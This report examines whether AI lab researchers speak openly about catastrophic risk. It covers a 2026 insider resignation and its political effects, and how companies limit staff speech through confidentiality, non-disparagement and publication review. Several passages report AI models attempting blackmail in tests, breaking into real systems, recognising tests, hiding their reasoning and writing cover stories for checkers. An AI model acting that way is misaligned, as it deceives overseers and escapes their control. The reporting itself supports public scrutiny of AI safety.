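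Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, replied to Nanda. He saw a huge difference between a lab employee saying there is a lot of risk and one saying "please shut everyone down including me". He thought a dozen respected people inside one lab could change what colleagues felt able to say, and in time what its leaders could say. He also thought a researcher should probably work elsewhere if his company withdrew his permission to speak because he mentioned in passing that he would rather everyone stopped. Nanda doubted that a few more names would matter when scientists as famous as Geoffrey Hinton had already spoken. He would have been shocked to see more than fifty employees, out of thousands, join in.

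Nanda may be right about the numbers, but his description of media appearances supports speaking openly. If researchers routinely sound calmer than they are, lawmakers will underestimate how worried the experts are, and lawmakers who are told to adjust for this still won't know by how much. One commenter had heard that some politicians, when told that many experts see a risk of extinction, ask whether those experts support stopping.

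Leahy and Gabe go further in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, saying that hiding one's beliefs in ways that predictably mislead people is lying, whatever the motive. That charge seems too strong for a researcher who simply turns down interviews, but it fits better when someone gives a cheerful interview about safety research and leaves out that he thinks the whole project should stop.

Another objection from the employees' side was about timing. A commenter who had signed a 2023 open letter calling for a pause now thought the call premature, because early calls can use up political support that a later pause will need. A defender of the post answered that experts can say they would prefer a coordinated stop without demanding one this year. He thought such a statement would remain useful for years.

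### Amodei's case against silence

Executives also make a version of this argument. In a November 2025 interview on the CBS programme *60 Minutes*, Amodei said that AI companies could end up like the cigarette and opioid makers, which knew about dangers and didn't talk about them. By September 2026 he thought this had already happened. "For too long the industry lied," he said, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). According to a Chinese summary, 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic CEO：AI行业太久没有告诉公众真相*, he said that neither a few technology giants nor self-regulation should decide how to prevent a disaster, and that voters and the general public must have a say. He also thinks warnings can give researchers more time. In PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026), he argued that researchers could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gave them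 an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability.

The cigarette comparison fits known facts better than forecasts. Anthropic knows that its models have attempted blackmail in tests and that criminals have used Claude, and hiding either would resemble what tobacco companies did. Nobody has observed an AI system taking over the world, so a company that says little about that possibility is withholding an opinion. A cigarette maker that admitted the danger and kept selling cigarettes wouldn't deserve much praise, so the comparison also raises Newport's question.

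When the interviewer asked Amodei who had elected him and Altman to make these decisions, he answered, "No one. Honestly, no one." But he still decides most of what Anthropic reveals, which is a further difficulty. Challenged about "safety theater", he said that people can verify some of what the company does now and that the rest depends on the future. Embedded evaluators would be a better answer if they could publish their findings without his approval.

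### Staying inside

Many safety researchers accept much of this and still think they can do more by being discreet. In Nanda's account, a large company is a loose bureaucracy. The people who approve interviews have the job of protecting its image, and have little to do with the engineers who might adopt a safer training method or the managers who decide on a launch. An insider can learn which of them will listen. Insiders can also prepare a company for hard choices, which an outside critic would probably struggle to do. For example, they can get it to warn investors that it may one day hold back a profitable model.

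One version of the argument is that if a worried researcher turns down a job, somebody less worried will take it. A commenter on Remmelt Ellen's *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* added that beliefs within an organisation tend to converge, so persuasive employees can shift views across the company. He suggested that engineers outside the safety team might be especially useful, because an "AI safety person" who talks about extinction is easy to dismiss. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours told Ellen that a job at a lab, even outside safety, can be the best step for some of its readers.

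Amodei makes a similar claim for Anthropic as a whole. He said at the Council on Foreign Relations that the company had often set an example for the industry, and that others had followed its lead on safety commitments within months. Rivals will copy a company only if it stays near the front of the race.

Ellen thinks such work gives the companies cover, because looking serious about safety helps them recruit idealistic researchers, lobby politicians and sell to consumers, and managers can later order those researchers to work on products. Ishual and Bagiński worry more that insiders will make one reasonable-looking compromise after another, until their reason for staying has gone from "I can change this company" to "someone worse would replace me". They suggest that anyone considering such a job ask how surprised they would be to end up quitting with regret, or just getting along.

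The replacement argument is strongest when one person decides alone. Ellen replies that a community can decide together, and that many people would notice if the organisations that recommend these jobs stopped doing so. Nanda doubts that even a mass resignation would stop companies from appearing to work on safety. He points out that much ordinary product work consists of getting models to do what people want, which companies could easily present to policymakers as safety research.

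Quiet influence has already been tried. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes years of private discussion between researchers, executives and the policymakers they could reach. The former OpenAI employee thinks this achieved little in Washington, and that the release of ChatGPT then made it irrelevant by changing what people could say. But another commenter pointed out that ChatGPT changed minds by showing what AI could do, which is not much of a success for outspoken researchers either.

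Some people can speak openly about risk and keep their jobs at AI companies. Soares noted that Evan Hubinger, for example, could say alarming things publicly and stay at Anthropic. The choice is harder for researchers who would lose influence by speaking out. So far, both sides of the debate over speaking openly rely mostly on anecdotes.

Insiders could provide better evidence by writing down which decisions they hope to change and what they expect the company to do without them, and leaving a copy with an outside evaluator. If quiet influence works, the record should later show some changes that cost the company a lot of money, such as a launch delayed for months, and that came before any outside pressure. If insiders mostly provide cover, the changes should cost it little. Researchers could test whether a safety team provides cover by describing an AI company to two groups of legislative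 staff, mentioning its safety team to only one, and asking both how urgently the company needs regulation. A company could also compare how often managers accept researchers' proposals before and after those same researchers speak publicly. If the rate barely changed, Nanda's main reason for caution would be much weaker.

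## What do public warnings from insiders change?

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 is the best case for studying what public warnings from insiders change. His warning reached far more people than earlier ones from AI company staff, and Congress, New York City and the heads of several companies all responded within weeks to the danger he described. Its effect is hard to isolate, because OpenAI and Anthropic had both admitted that summer that their models had broken into real computer systems, and some of what followed the warning would have happened without it.

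### The resignation

Coxon, who was 27, worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, with only the last four months at Anthropic. On the evening of 8 September he announced his resignation in a seven-post thread on X. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. He also wrote that executives express fear privately but choose sensible-sounding words for the press, and that a solution might require a temporary ban on making models more capable. The blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) goes through the thread in detail.

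He didn't accuse Anthropic of breaking its own safety rules. In an interview for *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026), he said he had not seen the company compromise safety to beat its competitors. He worried about what would come next, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He also said that models now know when someone is testing them. The thread contained a forecast, a policy demand and a claim about what his colleagues believe, but no report of a new incident.

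Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested, whereas Mills presumes that earlier researchers who resigned over safety kept theirs. Coxon still has equity in OpenAI, which would probably lose value if governments did what he wants. His warning cost him money, which is some evidence that he meant it.

The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report. By 13 September the first post had 169 million views. (Views count how often a post appears on a screen, so the number of people was smaller.)

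Several people who still worked at the companies then supported Coxon. Evan Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and estimated the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", as Stanciuc reported. The remark about the plan is more useful than the estimate because it describes the state of work that Hubinger leads, and a regulator could follow up by asking what Anthropic does have.

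Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that extinction "could happen in the next few years", according to Solender. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for "extreme caution", and two members of OpenAI's safety staff said the labs should slow down.

On CNN on 13 September, Dario Amodei agreed with Coxon about the danger but not the remedy. Coxon had raised the idea of a ban, while Amodei had written in an essay the day before that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". paddo complained that Amodei's agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing". That criticism is fair of the interview, but the essay also committed Anthropic to letting in embedded evaluators, and the company had begun working with them by November.

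### Congress and New York

Dozens of members of Congress called for action that week, most of them Democrats. The reaction was broader than after earlier warnings from OpenAI and Anthropic staff, according to BNN Bloomberg's *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026), a Reuters report, and it drew in lawmakers who don't often argue about AI. They had many different proposals:

- Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, promoted a bipartisan bill that would make developers build in a "kill switch" for a human to use.
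- Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar promised a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.
- Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI.
- Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, said he was working on a bill about catastrophic risks with John Thune, the Senate majority leader, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar.

Congressional leaders were in less of a hurry. Solender reported that the House had four working days left before a six-week recess, and that Speaker Mike Johnson planned to spend some of that time on a narrow bill about data centres. Many Democrats talked about taking up AI in 2027, if they won a majority. One senior Democrat, speaking anonymously, said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong," and added that extreme predictions usually damage the credibility of whoever makes them.

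The promised laws had not arrived by the end of November. Calls for federal restrictions were still growing, and states had led on regulation so far, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). President Trump had called the appeals for a slowdown a "hoax" that would weaken the United States against China, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful*. His administration did take a narrower step with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in late September, which advocated measures similar to Amodei's embedded evaluators.

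New York City moved faster, with the City Council scheduling a hearing for 5 October. Its speaker, Julie Menin, asked Coxon to testify. Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, were also expected, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). Meta had agreed early to send someone. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed after Menin's office warned them they could face subpoenas, and the Council subpoenaed SpaceX's AI unit when it didn't reply. One of the bills under consideration would give whistleblowers a share of the fines that AI companies pay after a reported violation. Others would let people harmed by AI sue developers in some circumstances, and require third-party checks of some systems before they are deployed in the city.

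A city council can't do much about superintelligence, but unlike a post on X, a council meeting lets members question a company's representative in public and wait for the answer.

### What did Coxon cause?

A warning caused a later event if the event would not have happened without it, or would have happened later or in a weaker form. Nobody can observe what would have happened in September if Coxon had not spoken, so the best available check is to see whether the event had already started before he spoke and whether the people involved say why they acted.

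| Event | Already under way on 8 September? | What Coxon probably added |
|---|---|---|
| Cruz, Thune and Klobuchar's bill | Yes. In late July Thune said he had been working on it "for quite a while" | Publicity |
| Sanders's bill for a pause | Yes, according to paddo | Publicity, perhaps an earlier announcement |
| Wider calls in Congress for new rules | Partly | A large share of the sudden increase |
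| Coxon's invitation to New York | No | Nearly all of it |
| Amodei's and Altman's calls to slow down | Yes | Perhaps the timing |
| Anthropic's training delay | Not as far as anyone has said | Unclear, perhaps little |

Executives' calls for a slowdown are the easiest change to credit to Coxon by mistake. Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* four days after the thread, and The New Voice of Ukraine correctly describes the essay as coming after Hubinger's statement, but the idea was older. On 28 July, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had released a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. It had 1,134 signatures that day, according to Stan's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026), and later 1,171. Pachocki was among the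 signatories.

Amodei used the same phrase as the employees and gave two reasons for changing his mind. One was that AI progress had sped up since roughly the summer because AI was helping to build its successors, and the other was the Hugging Face break-in. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quotes Sam Altman's reply that pacing had been "a primary topic of discussions" at OpenAI in recent weeks. Anthropic is unlikely to have drafted a three-step plan, and agreed to give outsiders access like an employee's, between a Tuesday evening and a Saturday. But Coxon may well have affected the date of publication, or made rivals more willing to agree in public.

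Altman's reply also contains a much clearer case of cause and effect. He called Amodei's commitment to embedded evaluators "a great idea" and said that OpenAI would do the same. Here an insider's public statement led a competitor to make a specific promise and to acknowledge what prompted it, though a chief executive is better placed than other insiders to get such a response.

The training delay is harder to classify. On 30 November, Amodei revealed that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The main aims were to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) and to improve its alignment. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes him as writing that no incident had prompted the delay. He also announced an experimental 14-day wait before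 Anthropic uses each new frontier model for research on making models more capable. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post described another sacrifice, saying that Anthropic was moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities work to alignment and safety.

By Amodei's account, the company simply raised its own standards, and there is no direct evidence that Coxon changed them. Months of public alarm might still have made these decisions easier, and Amodei would have little reason to say so.

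The delay may not have reduced the risk by much either. The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's forecasting group, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, called the essay a step in the right direction that doesn't go far enough. The group's forecasters estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. If they are right, Coxon's contribution was at most a few days, even if he deserves full credit for the delay.

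### What unnamed employees can show

In late November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported anonymous warnings from more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. The sources said many employees no longer believed the strongest unreleased models could be safely released. The models had become difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some had hidden their reasoning or written a "cover story" to satisfy whoever was checking it. Some staff thought the problem was fixable, others wanted to keep the best models for internal use, and others wanted to stop training new ones.

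Two dozen people are enough to show that the debate exists, but not how many employees share the fear. Suppose the two companies together have 10,000 staff. If 5% thought the models were too dangerous to release, that would be 500 people, and a good reporter could find 25 of them. She could also find 25 if the figure were 60%, and the article would read the same because "many" would be true in both cases.

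Readers also can't tell whether the sources saw the tests themselves or heard about them secondhand, or how many sources were describing the same meeting. Some of the people who described the debates worked outside the companies.

The companies' replies add some support, since neither disputed that the debates were taking place. An OpenAI spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and an Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the hardest safety work was still ahead. Anthropic also mentioned that it had delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security, and Amodei's essay gave the details six days later. The article can't have caused that delay, which had already happened when Anthropic replied. The article did give top Democrats a reason to demand restrictions.

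More than a thousand people signed their names to a request for better tools in July. The people who told Axios that their companies might be unable to control their own models stayed anonymous, and the man who publicly suggested a ban had already resigned. We would expect this pattern if staff were afraid to make strong statements, but also if few of them agreed with such statements. An anonymous survey of all staff, run by an outside evaluator, could distinguish between these explanations and would cost much less than a six-week delay.

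### Why earlier warnings changed less

Insiders and scientists had given similar warnings for years. In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, asked every AI lab to pause the training of its most powerful systems for at least six months, but the leading labs did not pause. Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026. According to paddo, Leike's announcement got about 6 million views and Sharma's about 1 million, so Coxon's got about 28 times as many as Leike's.

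Expertise doesn't explain the difference, since Leike and Sharma specialised in safety and Coxon did not.

paddo thinks that the replies made the difference. Senior colleagues had mostly met earlier resignations with silence, but this time they confirmed the warning. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz called this a preference cascade, in which people reveal a view they had kept private once they see others do so. The timing fits, since Hubinger's reply was out by the next morning. But popular posts also attract replies from important people, so the reach could have produced some of the support as well as the other way round.

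The publicity was also well organised. The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive quoting Coxon 18 minutes before his thread appeared, and three accounts that cover AI policy shared the thread within 15 minutes. That could have helped the thread spread quickly at first, but it is unlikely to account for 169 million views, because many press launches get little attention.

The summer's incidents surely mattered, because a warning that AI might escape human control is more believable after some AI has done so. But they don't seem to have been enough by themselves. The July statement also came after OpenAI had revealed the Hugging Face break-in, and it had far more signatories, several of them famous, yet it drew less reaction in Congress than Coxon's warning. Coxon wrote that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade", which is easier for a member of Congress to repeat on television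 than the July statement's request for "technical and governance tools".

Circumstances had also changed since 2023. Amodei writes that a pause made little sense then, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. On this view, the early warnings failed partly because they came too soon, so a warning's success is a poor guide to whether it was correct.

### What the public believes

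Garfinkle (2026) writes in *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream* that the message was old and the public had only now become frightened enough to accept it. But many people seem to have believed it already. In a May 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,415 American adults, 61% said that AI could threaten civilisation. Agreeing with a pollster that something could happen takes little conviction, so Coxon may have changed how much people cared more than what they thought possible. Pollsters could show this only by asking an identically worded question before and after 8 September, and by also asking people to rank AI against other issues.

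Older research suggests that people can be more persuasive when they argue against their own interest. *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator* (Walster, Aronson and Abrahams, 1966) describes how people responded to arguments about the powers of courts and prosecutors, attributed to either a prosecutor or a convicted criminal. The criminal persuaded hardly anyone when he argued for weaker courts, but he did about as well as the prosecutor or better when he argued for stronger ones, against his own interest. A researcher who gives up his shares to criticise his employer should benefit from the same effect. Hubinger's case is less clear, because a reader who thinks that talk of extinction attracts investors won't see his reply as against his interest.

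Researchers could test this by showing Coxon's thread to randomly chosen groups. One would see only the thread, another would also see Hubinger's reply, and a third would read about the summer's incidents first. If the reply raised support for regulation much more than the incidents did, paddo's explanation would look stronger.

Critics worry that even a persuasive warning about extinction may do harm by drawing attention away from existing problems. The writer Richard Seymour makes this argument in *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (Jacobin, 2026), and Sarah Shoker, formerly of OpenAI, has said something similar about military AI. Hoes and Gilardi tested the idea in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (PNAS, 2025). They ran three survey experiments, preregistered before any data were collected, with 10,800 participants in the United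 States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms (such as bias and misinformation), or emphasised its benefits. They then rated how much different risks worried them.

The catastrophic headlines made participants more worried about catastrophe but not less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them much more to begin with. This is good evidence against the simple version of the distraction argument, in which people have a fixed amount of worry, so worrying about extinction leaves less for other harms.

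But the experiments measured worry shortly after people read headlines. Politicians and newspapers have limited time, and a hearing about superintelligence could displace one about biased hiring software even if voters care about both. The week of Coxon's warning provides a little evidence against such displacement too. Extinction dominated the news, but the one AI-related bill that House leaders planned to bring to a vote was about data centres.

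## How do companies limit what their staff say and publish?

AI companies control staff speech through contracts, reviews of research papers and press rules, and managers can make life hard for a critic without using any rule. All of these have legitimate purposes, but they can also stop a safety concern from becoming public. For example, if Jacob Coxon had attached an unpublished test result to his resignation thread, Anthropic could probably have sued him, however useful the result was to the public.

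Most of the public evidence is about OpenAI. That may be because OpenAI is stricter than its rivals, or because more of its staff have left and talked about it. If a company's rules stopped all its staff from talking, there would be almost no public evidence of those rules.

### Confidentiality agreements and leak investigations

AI companies have good reasons to keep secrets. A thief who copied a model's weights could run the model without its safeguards, and a rival could save months of work by learning how a company trained its model. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) classes "unauthorized disclosure to third parties, including media leaks" as misconduct. Taking documents out of the company's computer system counts as theft unless the law protects it. When OpenAI (2026) announced the policy in January, it said that neither current nor former employees may disclose trade secrets,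 because of the technology's implications for national security. Protected disclosures, such as some reports to government agencies, are exempt.

But these agreements also rule out criticism based on anything an employee saw inside the company, as a former OpenAI employee now at METR pointed out in the comments on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 LessWrong post about the company's exit agreements. For example, Fortune (2024) reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI staff had only nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o before its launch. An employee who gave that number under her own name would have risked her job. She could more safely have said that the testing felt rushed, but the company could easily have dismissed that as opinion.

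Companies enforce these agreements by investigating leaks and dismissing people. In spring 2024 OpenAI dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information, as The Information first reported. Aschenbrenner belonged to the superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. Izmailov worked on reasoning and had also spent time on the safety team. Silicon UK reported that the dismissals followed an internal investigation. Neither outlet could establish what they had allegedly leaked.

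Aschenbrenner gave his side in a podcast interview that June, which Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* summarised. He had written a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or key algorithms. He showed it to a few colleagues and leaders, most of whom called it helpful. After a major security incident a few weeks later, he said, he sent it to a couple of board members. The board pressed management about security, management was unhappy with him, and human resources gave him a formal warning.

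He was dismissed several months later, in a case involving a different document, about safety and security measures, which he had shared with outside researchers. He said he had removed everything sensitive and that staff shared documents like this all the time. OpenAI told him the document did contain something sensitive, a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He answered that the company had already published its goal of solving alignment within four years. He also said OpenAI had told him he would only have got another warning if not for the security memo.

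OpenAI did not respond when Transformer asked for comment, and Izmailov does not seem to have given a public account. The published goal only partly supports Aschenbrenner. A company can hope to solve alignment by 2027 without expecting AGI by then, so the line may have revealed something new. Still, it is hard to see how a thief could have used it.

If Aschenbrenner is right that the memo decided the matter, OpenAI punished him for warning its own board, whose job is to oversee management. His story also shows how a company could use a confidentiality rule selectively. If 200 employees technically broke the rules in a year by each sharing a document with an outsider, the company could investigate only five, all of them critics, without making up a charge. Outsiders could not check for this without comparing the five with the other 195, using records that only the company has. The same doubt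 applies to OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers in October 2026 for mishandling sensitive information, since all three had been posting regularly about AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026).

### Non-disparagement clauses

When a company and a departing employee settle a dispute, they sometimes agree not to insult each other in public, and the employee may be paid for agreeing. OpenAI's exit agreements went much further. From 2017 or earlier, the company asked departing staff to promise not to criticise it for the rest of their lives, according to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*. Signers also promised to keep the agreement secret and accepted liability for any damage to OpenAI if they broke it.

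The promise covered criticism based on public information. Whistleblower Network News quotes Kelsey Piper, the Vox journalist who revealed the agreements in May 2024, as saying that a former employee could have broken the agreement by telling a friend that OpenAI's latest published paper was low-quality.

OpenAI used people's shares to pressure them to sign. Much of the pay at an AI company comes as shares that vest, or become the employee's own, over several years. People who refused to sign risked losing shares that had already vested, or being unable to sell them. Business Insider reported that the wording had been standard since 2019. Some people had seven days to sign, and OpenAI pushed back when at least two of them asked for more time.

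Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI and left in April 2024, refused to sign an agreement that would have stopped him from criticising the company. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that he risked nearly $2 million in vested shares by refusing. He was still not free to reveal the company's secrets.

OpenAI and Sam Altman later said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares. But a threat can work even if nobody carries it out. If a former employee with $2 million in shares thinks a critical blog post has a 5% chance of costing her all of them, writing it has an expected cost of $100,000 and probably earns her nothing.

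It's unclear how many people kept quiet for this reason. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimated that over 500 people may have signed non-disparagement agreements, of whom only five had publicly said that OpenAI had released them. The post raised particular concern about former staff who had gone on to test AI models or work on AI policy for governments, although some of the people it first listed replied that they had never signed.

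Others thought the agreement was less powerful than it looked. Jacob Hilton argued that one provision, which the post treated as a ban on doing anything to harm OpenAI's business, only stopped people from stealing its business relationships. The former employee now at METR had signed, but assumed that the clause didn't cover reasonable, factual criticism, and later heard from lawyers that the whole agreement was probably unenforceable. This person couldn't remember the financial threat ever affecting a decision. Wanting a reputation for keeping agreements, so that AI companies would trust METR staff with confidential information, probably did have some effect. An unenforceable clause can therefore still restrain careful people, whose criticism would often be the most reliable.

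The secrecy also misled people who didn't know about the agreements, because they could take the lack of criticism from former staff as a sign that they had few complaints. The post suggested a remedy based on the "warrant canary", a statement on a company's website that it has never received a secret government order for customer data. If an order arrives, the company deletes the statement. Under the proposal, former OpenAI staff who were free to speak would say so publicly, which would make the silence of the others more noticeable. One person who tried to do this had to ask OpenAI for permission to mention the release, because the company's email had lifted the ban on criticism but not the promise to keep the agreement secret.

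OpenAI's reversal took about a week. It first told Piper that it had never cancelled vested shares and wouldn't do so if people declined to sign. She asked whether this was a change of policy, and the company replied, "This statement reflects reality." Altman then apologised in a post, quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, saying that he hadn't known about the provision and should have. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, who had signed separation agreements with this wording, told staff that his team had caught the problem about a month earlier. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that on 23 May OpenAI promised former employees in writing that it would not cancel their vested shares. The company also released most of them from the ban on criticism, except where the ban was mutual.

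According to Quartz, OpenAI also said it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard departure paperwork. Its January 2026 announcement mentions only confidentiality agreements as still binding on former staff. Someone who leaves today can therefore probably criticise OpenAI on the basis of public information, but outsiders can't confirm this because the company's published policy doesn't include the exit agreement. People with mutual non-disparagement clauses may still have to keep quiet. It isn't certain that the releases are valid either, because the original agreement required both sides to sign any change, and the former employee at METR wasn't sure that an informal email counted.

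### Review before publication

Scientists at AI companies usually need permission to publish their work. Reviewers look for trade secrets and mistakes, and they can stop a paper that would help an attacker. They can also hold back a result because it embarrasses the company.

In 2020 Google introduced an extra review for "sensitive topics", according to Reuters' *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (2020). Researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations teams before starting work on subjects such as face analysis or sorting people by race, gender or political affiliation. The list also included China, the oil industry, self-driving vehicles and bias in Google's own services, according to Insurance Journal's *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020). Three employees said the policy began that June,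 as Business Recorder reported. In at least three cases Google asked researchers not to cast its technology in a negative light. A senior manager told researchers to "take great care to strike a positive tone" in a paper on recommendation systems, but added that this didn't mean hiding from the real challenges. Google declined to comment.

Public relations staff who see a project before it starts can discourage a study that would have found a problem, and if the study is never done, there are no results to leak.

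Reviewers who see only finished papers can also mislead readers by blocking some papers, even if they leave the rest unchanged. Suppose researchers complete 20 sound studies of a product, and 10 of them find a serious problem. If reviewers block half of the critical studies, outsiders read 5 critical papers and 10 favourable ones. Every paper they read is accurate, but only a third report a serious problem, compared with half of all the studies completed.

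Google DeepMind tightened its own rules some years later. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) summarised a Financial Times report in which seven current and former scientists described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy. According to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), the changes included a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One researcher could not imagine the company releasing its work on the transformer, the design behind modern language models, if that work were new today.

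Commercial secrecy is enough to explain an embargo on a new training method, which people worried about fast AI progress might even welcome, but it doesn't explain everything the scientists described. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reported that the company had also held back work showing that Google's own models performed worse than others, and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Customers and regulators would want to know about both. If a paper describes a fault in a model already on sale, people keep using the model for six months without knowing about the fault.

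At OpenAI, the complaints were about economic research. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* recounts a late 2025 Wired report that the company had become "more guarded" about publishing negative findings, such as data on the jobs AI might replace, and that at least two employees had left over this. One was the economic researcher Tom Cunningham, who now works at METR. His farewell message described a tension between doing serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. OpenAI replied that it had only expanded the team's scope, according to CleanTechnica's *OpenAI Pushing Propaganda Over Research, Researchers Who Quit Argue* (2025).

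Both accounts could be true. A team with a wider brief might publish less about job losses because it had other work, even if nobody blocked a paper. A list of the papers the team proposed, with the reason for each refusal, would help settle the matter.

OpenAI's safety researchers had complained earlier about limits on publishing. In an interview for *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" on colleagues who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI, and said that communications and lobbying staff had a growing influence over what was appropriate to publish. An OpenAI spokesperson responded that the company considered "rigorous debate" about AI risks crucial. Miles Brundage, who led a team preparing for AGI, left in October 2024, and Fortune noted that he was not the first person at OpenAI to have problems over research he wanted to publish. OpenAI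 disbanded his team when he left and moved its economists under a new chief economist, about a year before Cunningham's departure.

### Press rules and informal pressure

Employees generally need permission to speak to journalists, and managers can withdraw it, according to Neel Nanda's account of large companies. The rule has a sensible purpose, since a reporter may present one engineer's guess as the company's position, and an unprepared speaker may reveal a secret. But a headline quoting one of its own researchers saying that AI might kill everyone would be among the most damaging for an AI company, so companies are likely to apply the rule most strictly to the most serious concerns.

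Companies can also discourage criticism without written rules. The former OpenAI employee at METR thought such informal power, along with confidentiality agreements, did more to limit criticism of AI companies than non-disparagement clauses. A company might become less willing to collaborate with a critic, enforce confidentiality more strictly against them, or lie to staff about the critic's conduct. It might also dismiss the critic's friends who still work there, or make their lives harder. These methods can affect people outside the company, including evaluators who need its permission to test its models. Some researchers also hold back by choice, because they want to be seen as neutral experts rather than campaigners.

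Changes to teams are harder to interpret. Kokotajlo told Goldman in August 2024 that the number of people working on AGI safety at OpenAI had fallen from about 30 to about 16. He thought people had been "individually giving up". OpenAI had also dissolved the superalignment team, though some members moved to teams where they could do similar work. A researcher who loses her team may lose the colleagues and computing power she needs to check whether a worry is correct. But companies frequently reorganise for ordinary reasons, so a smaller safety team is weak evidence that anyone wanted to silence it.

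A dismissal can be just as ambiguous. Sayidali and colleagues write that in January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said it had dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and that her objections had nothing to do with it. Most of her former colleagues, like outsiders, can't tell who is right. They only know that she objected to a launch and soon lost her job, which might be enough to keep them quiet even if OpenAI's account is true.

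OpenAI's written policy covers subtle retaliation, such as deliberately isolating someone, but excludes "honest feedback or performance management". A manager could punish a critic with a bad performance review, and the critic would have to prove that the review was dishonest.

### Can employees give a probability of catastrophe?

An employee who says that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone reveals no trade secret but may badly embarrass their employer, so the company's reaction is a good test of how much it tolerates opinions. The clearest case is Evan Hubinger, whom Ali (2026) describes as Anthropic's head of alignment stress-testing, and who estimated the chance at more than 10%.

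| Company | Public rule on personal forecasts | Known practice in 2025 and 2026 | Current employee who gave a figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | None known | Several staff publicly agreed with Coxon | Hubinger, with no reported penalty |
| OpenAI | None known; the policy on leaks covers confidential information | The chief scientist urged "extreme caution", and two safety staff said the labs should slow down | No clear case |
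| Google DeepMind | None known | Nanda says large companies guard interviews more closely than social media posts | No clear case |
| Meta | Nothing public | Nothing public | Nothing public |
| Microsoft | Nothing public | Nothing public | Nothing public |
| xAI | Nothing public | Nothing public | Nothing public |

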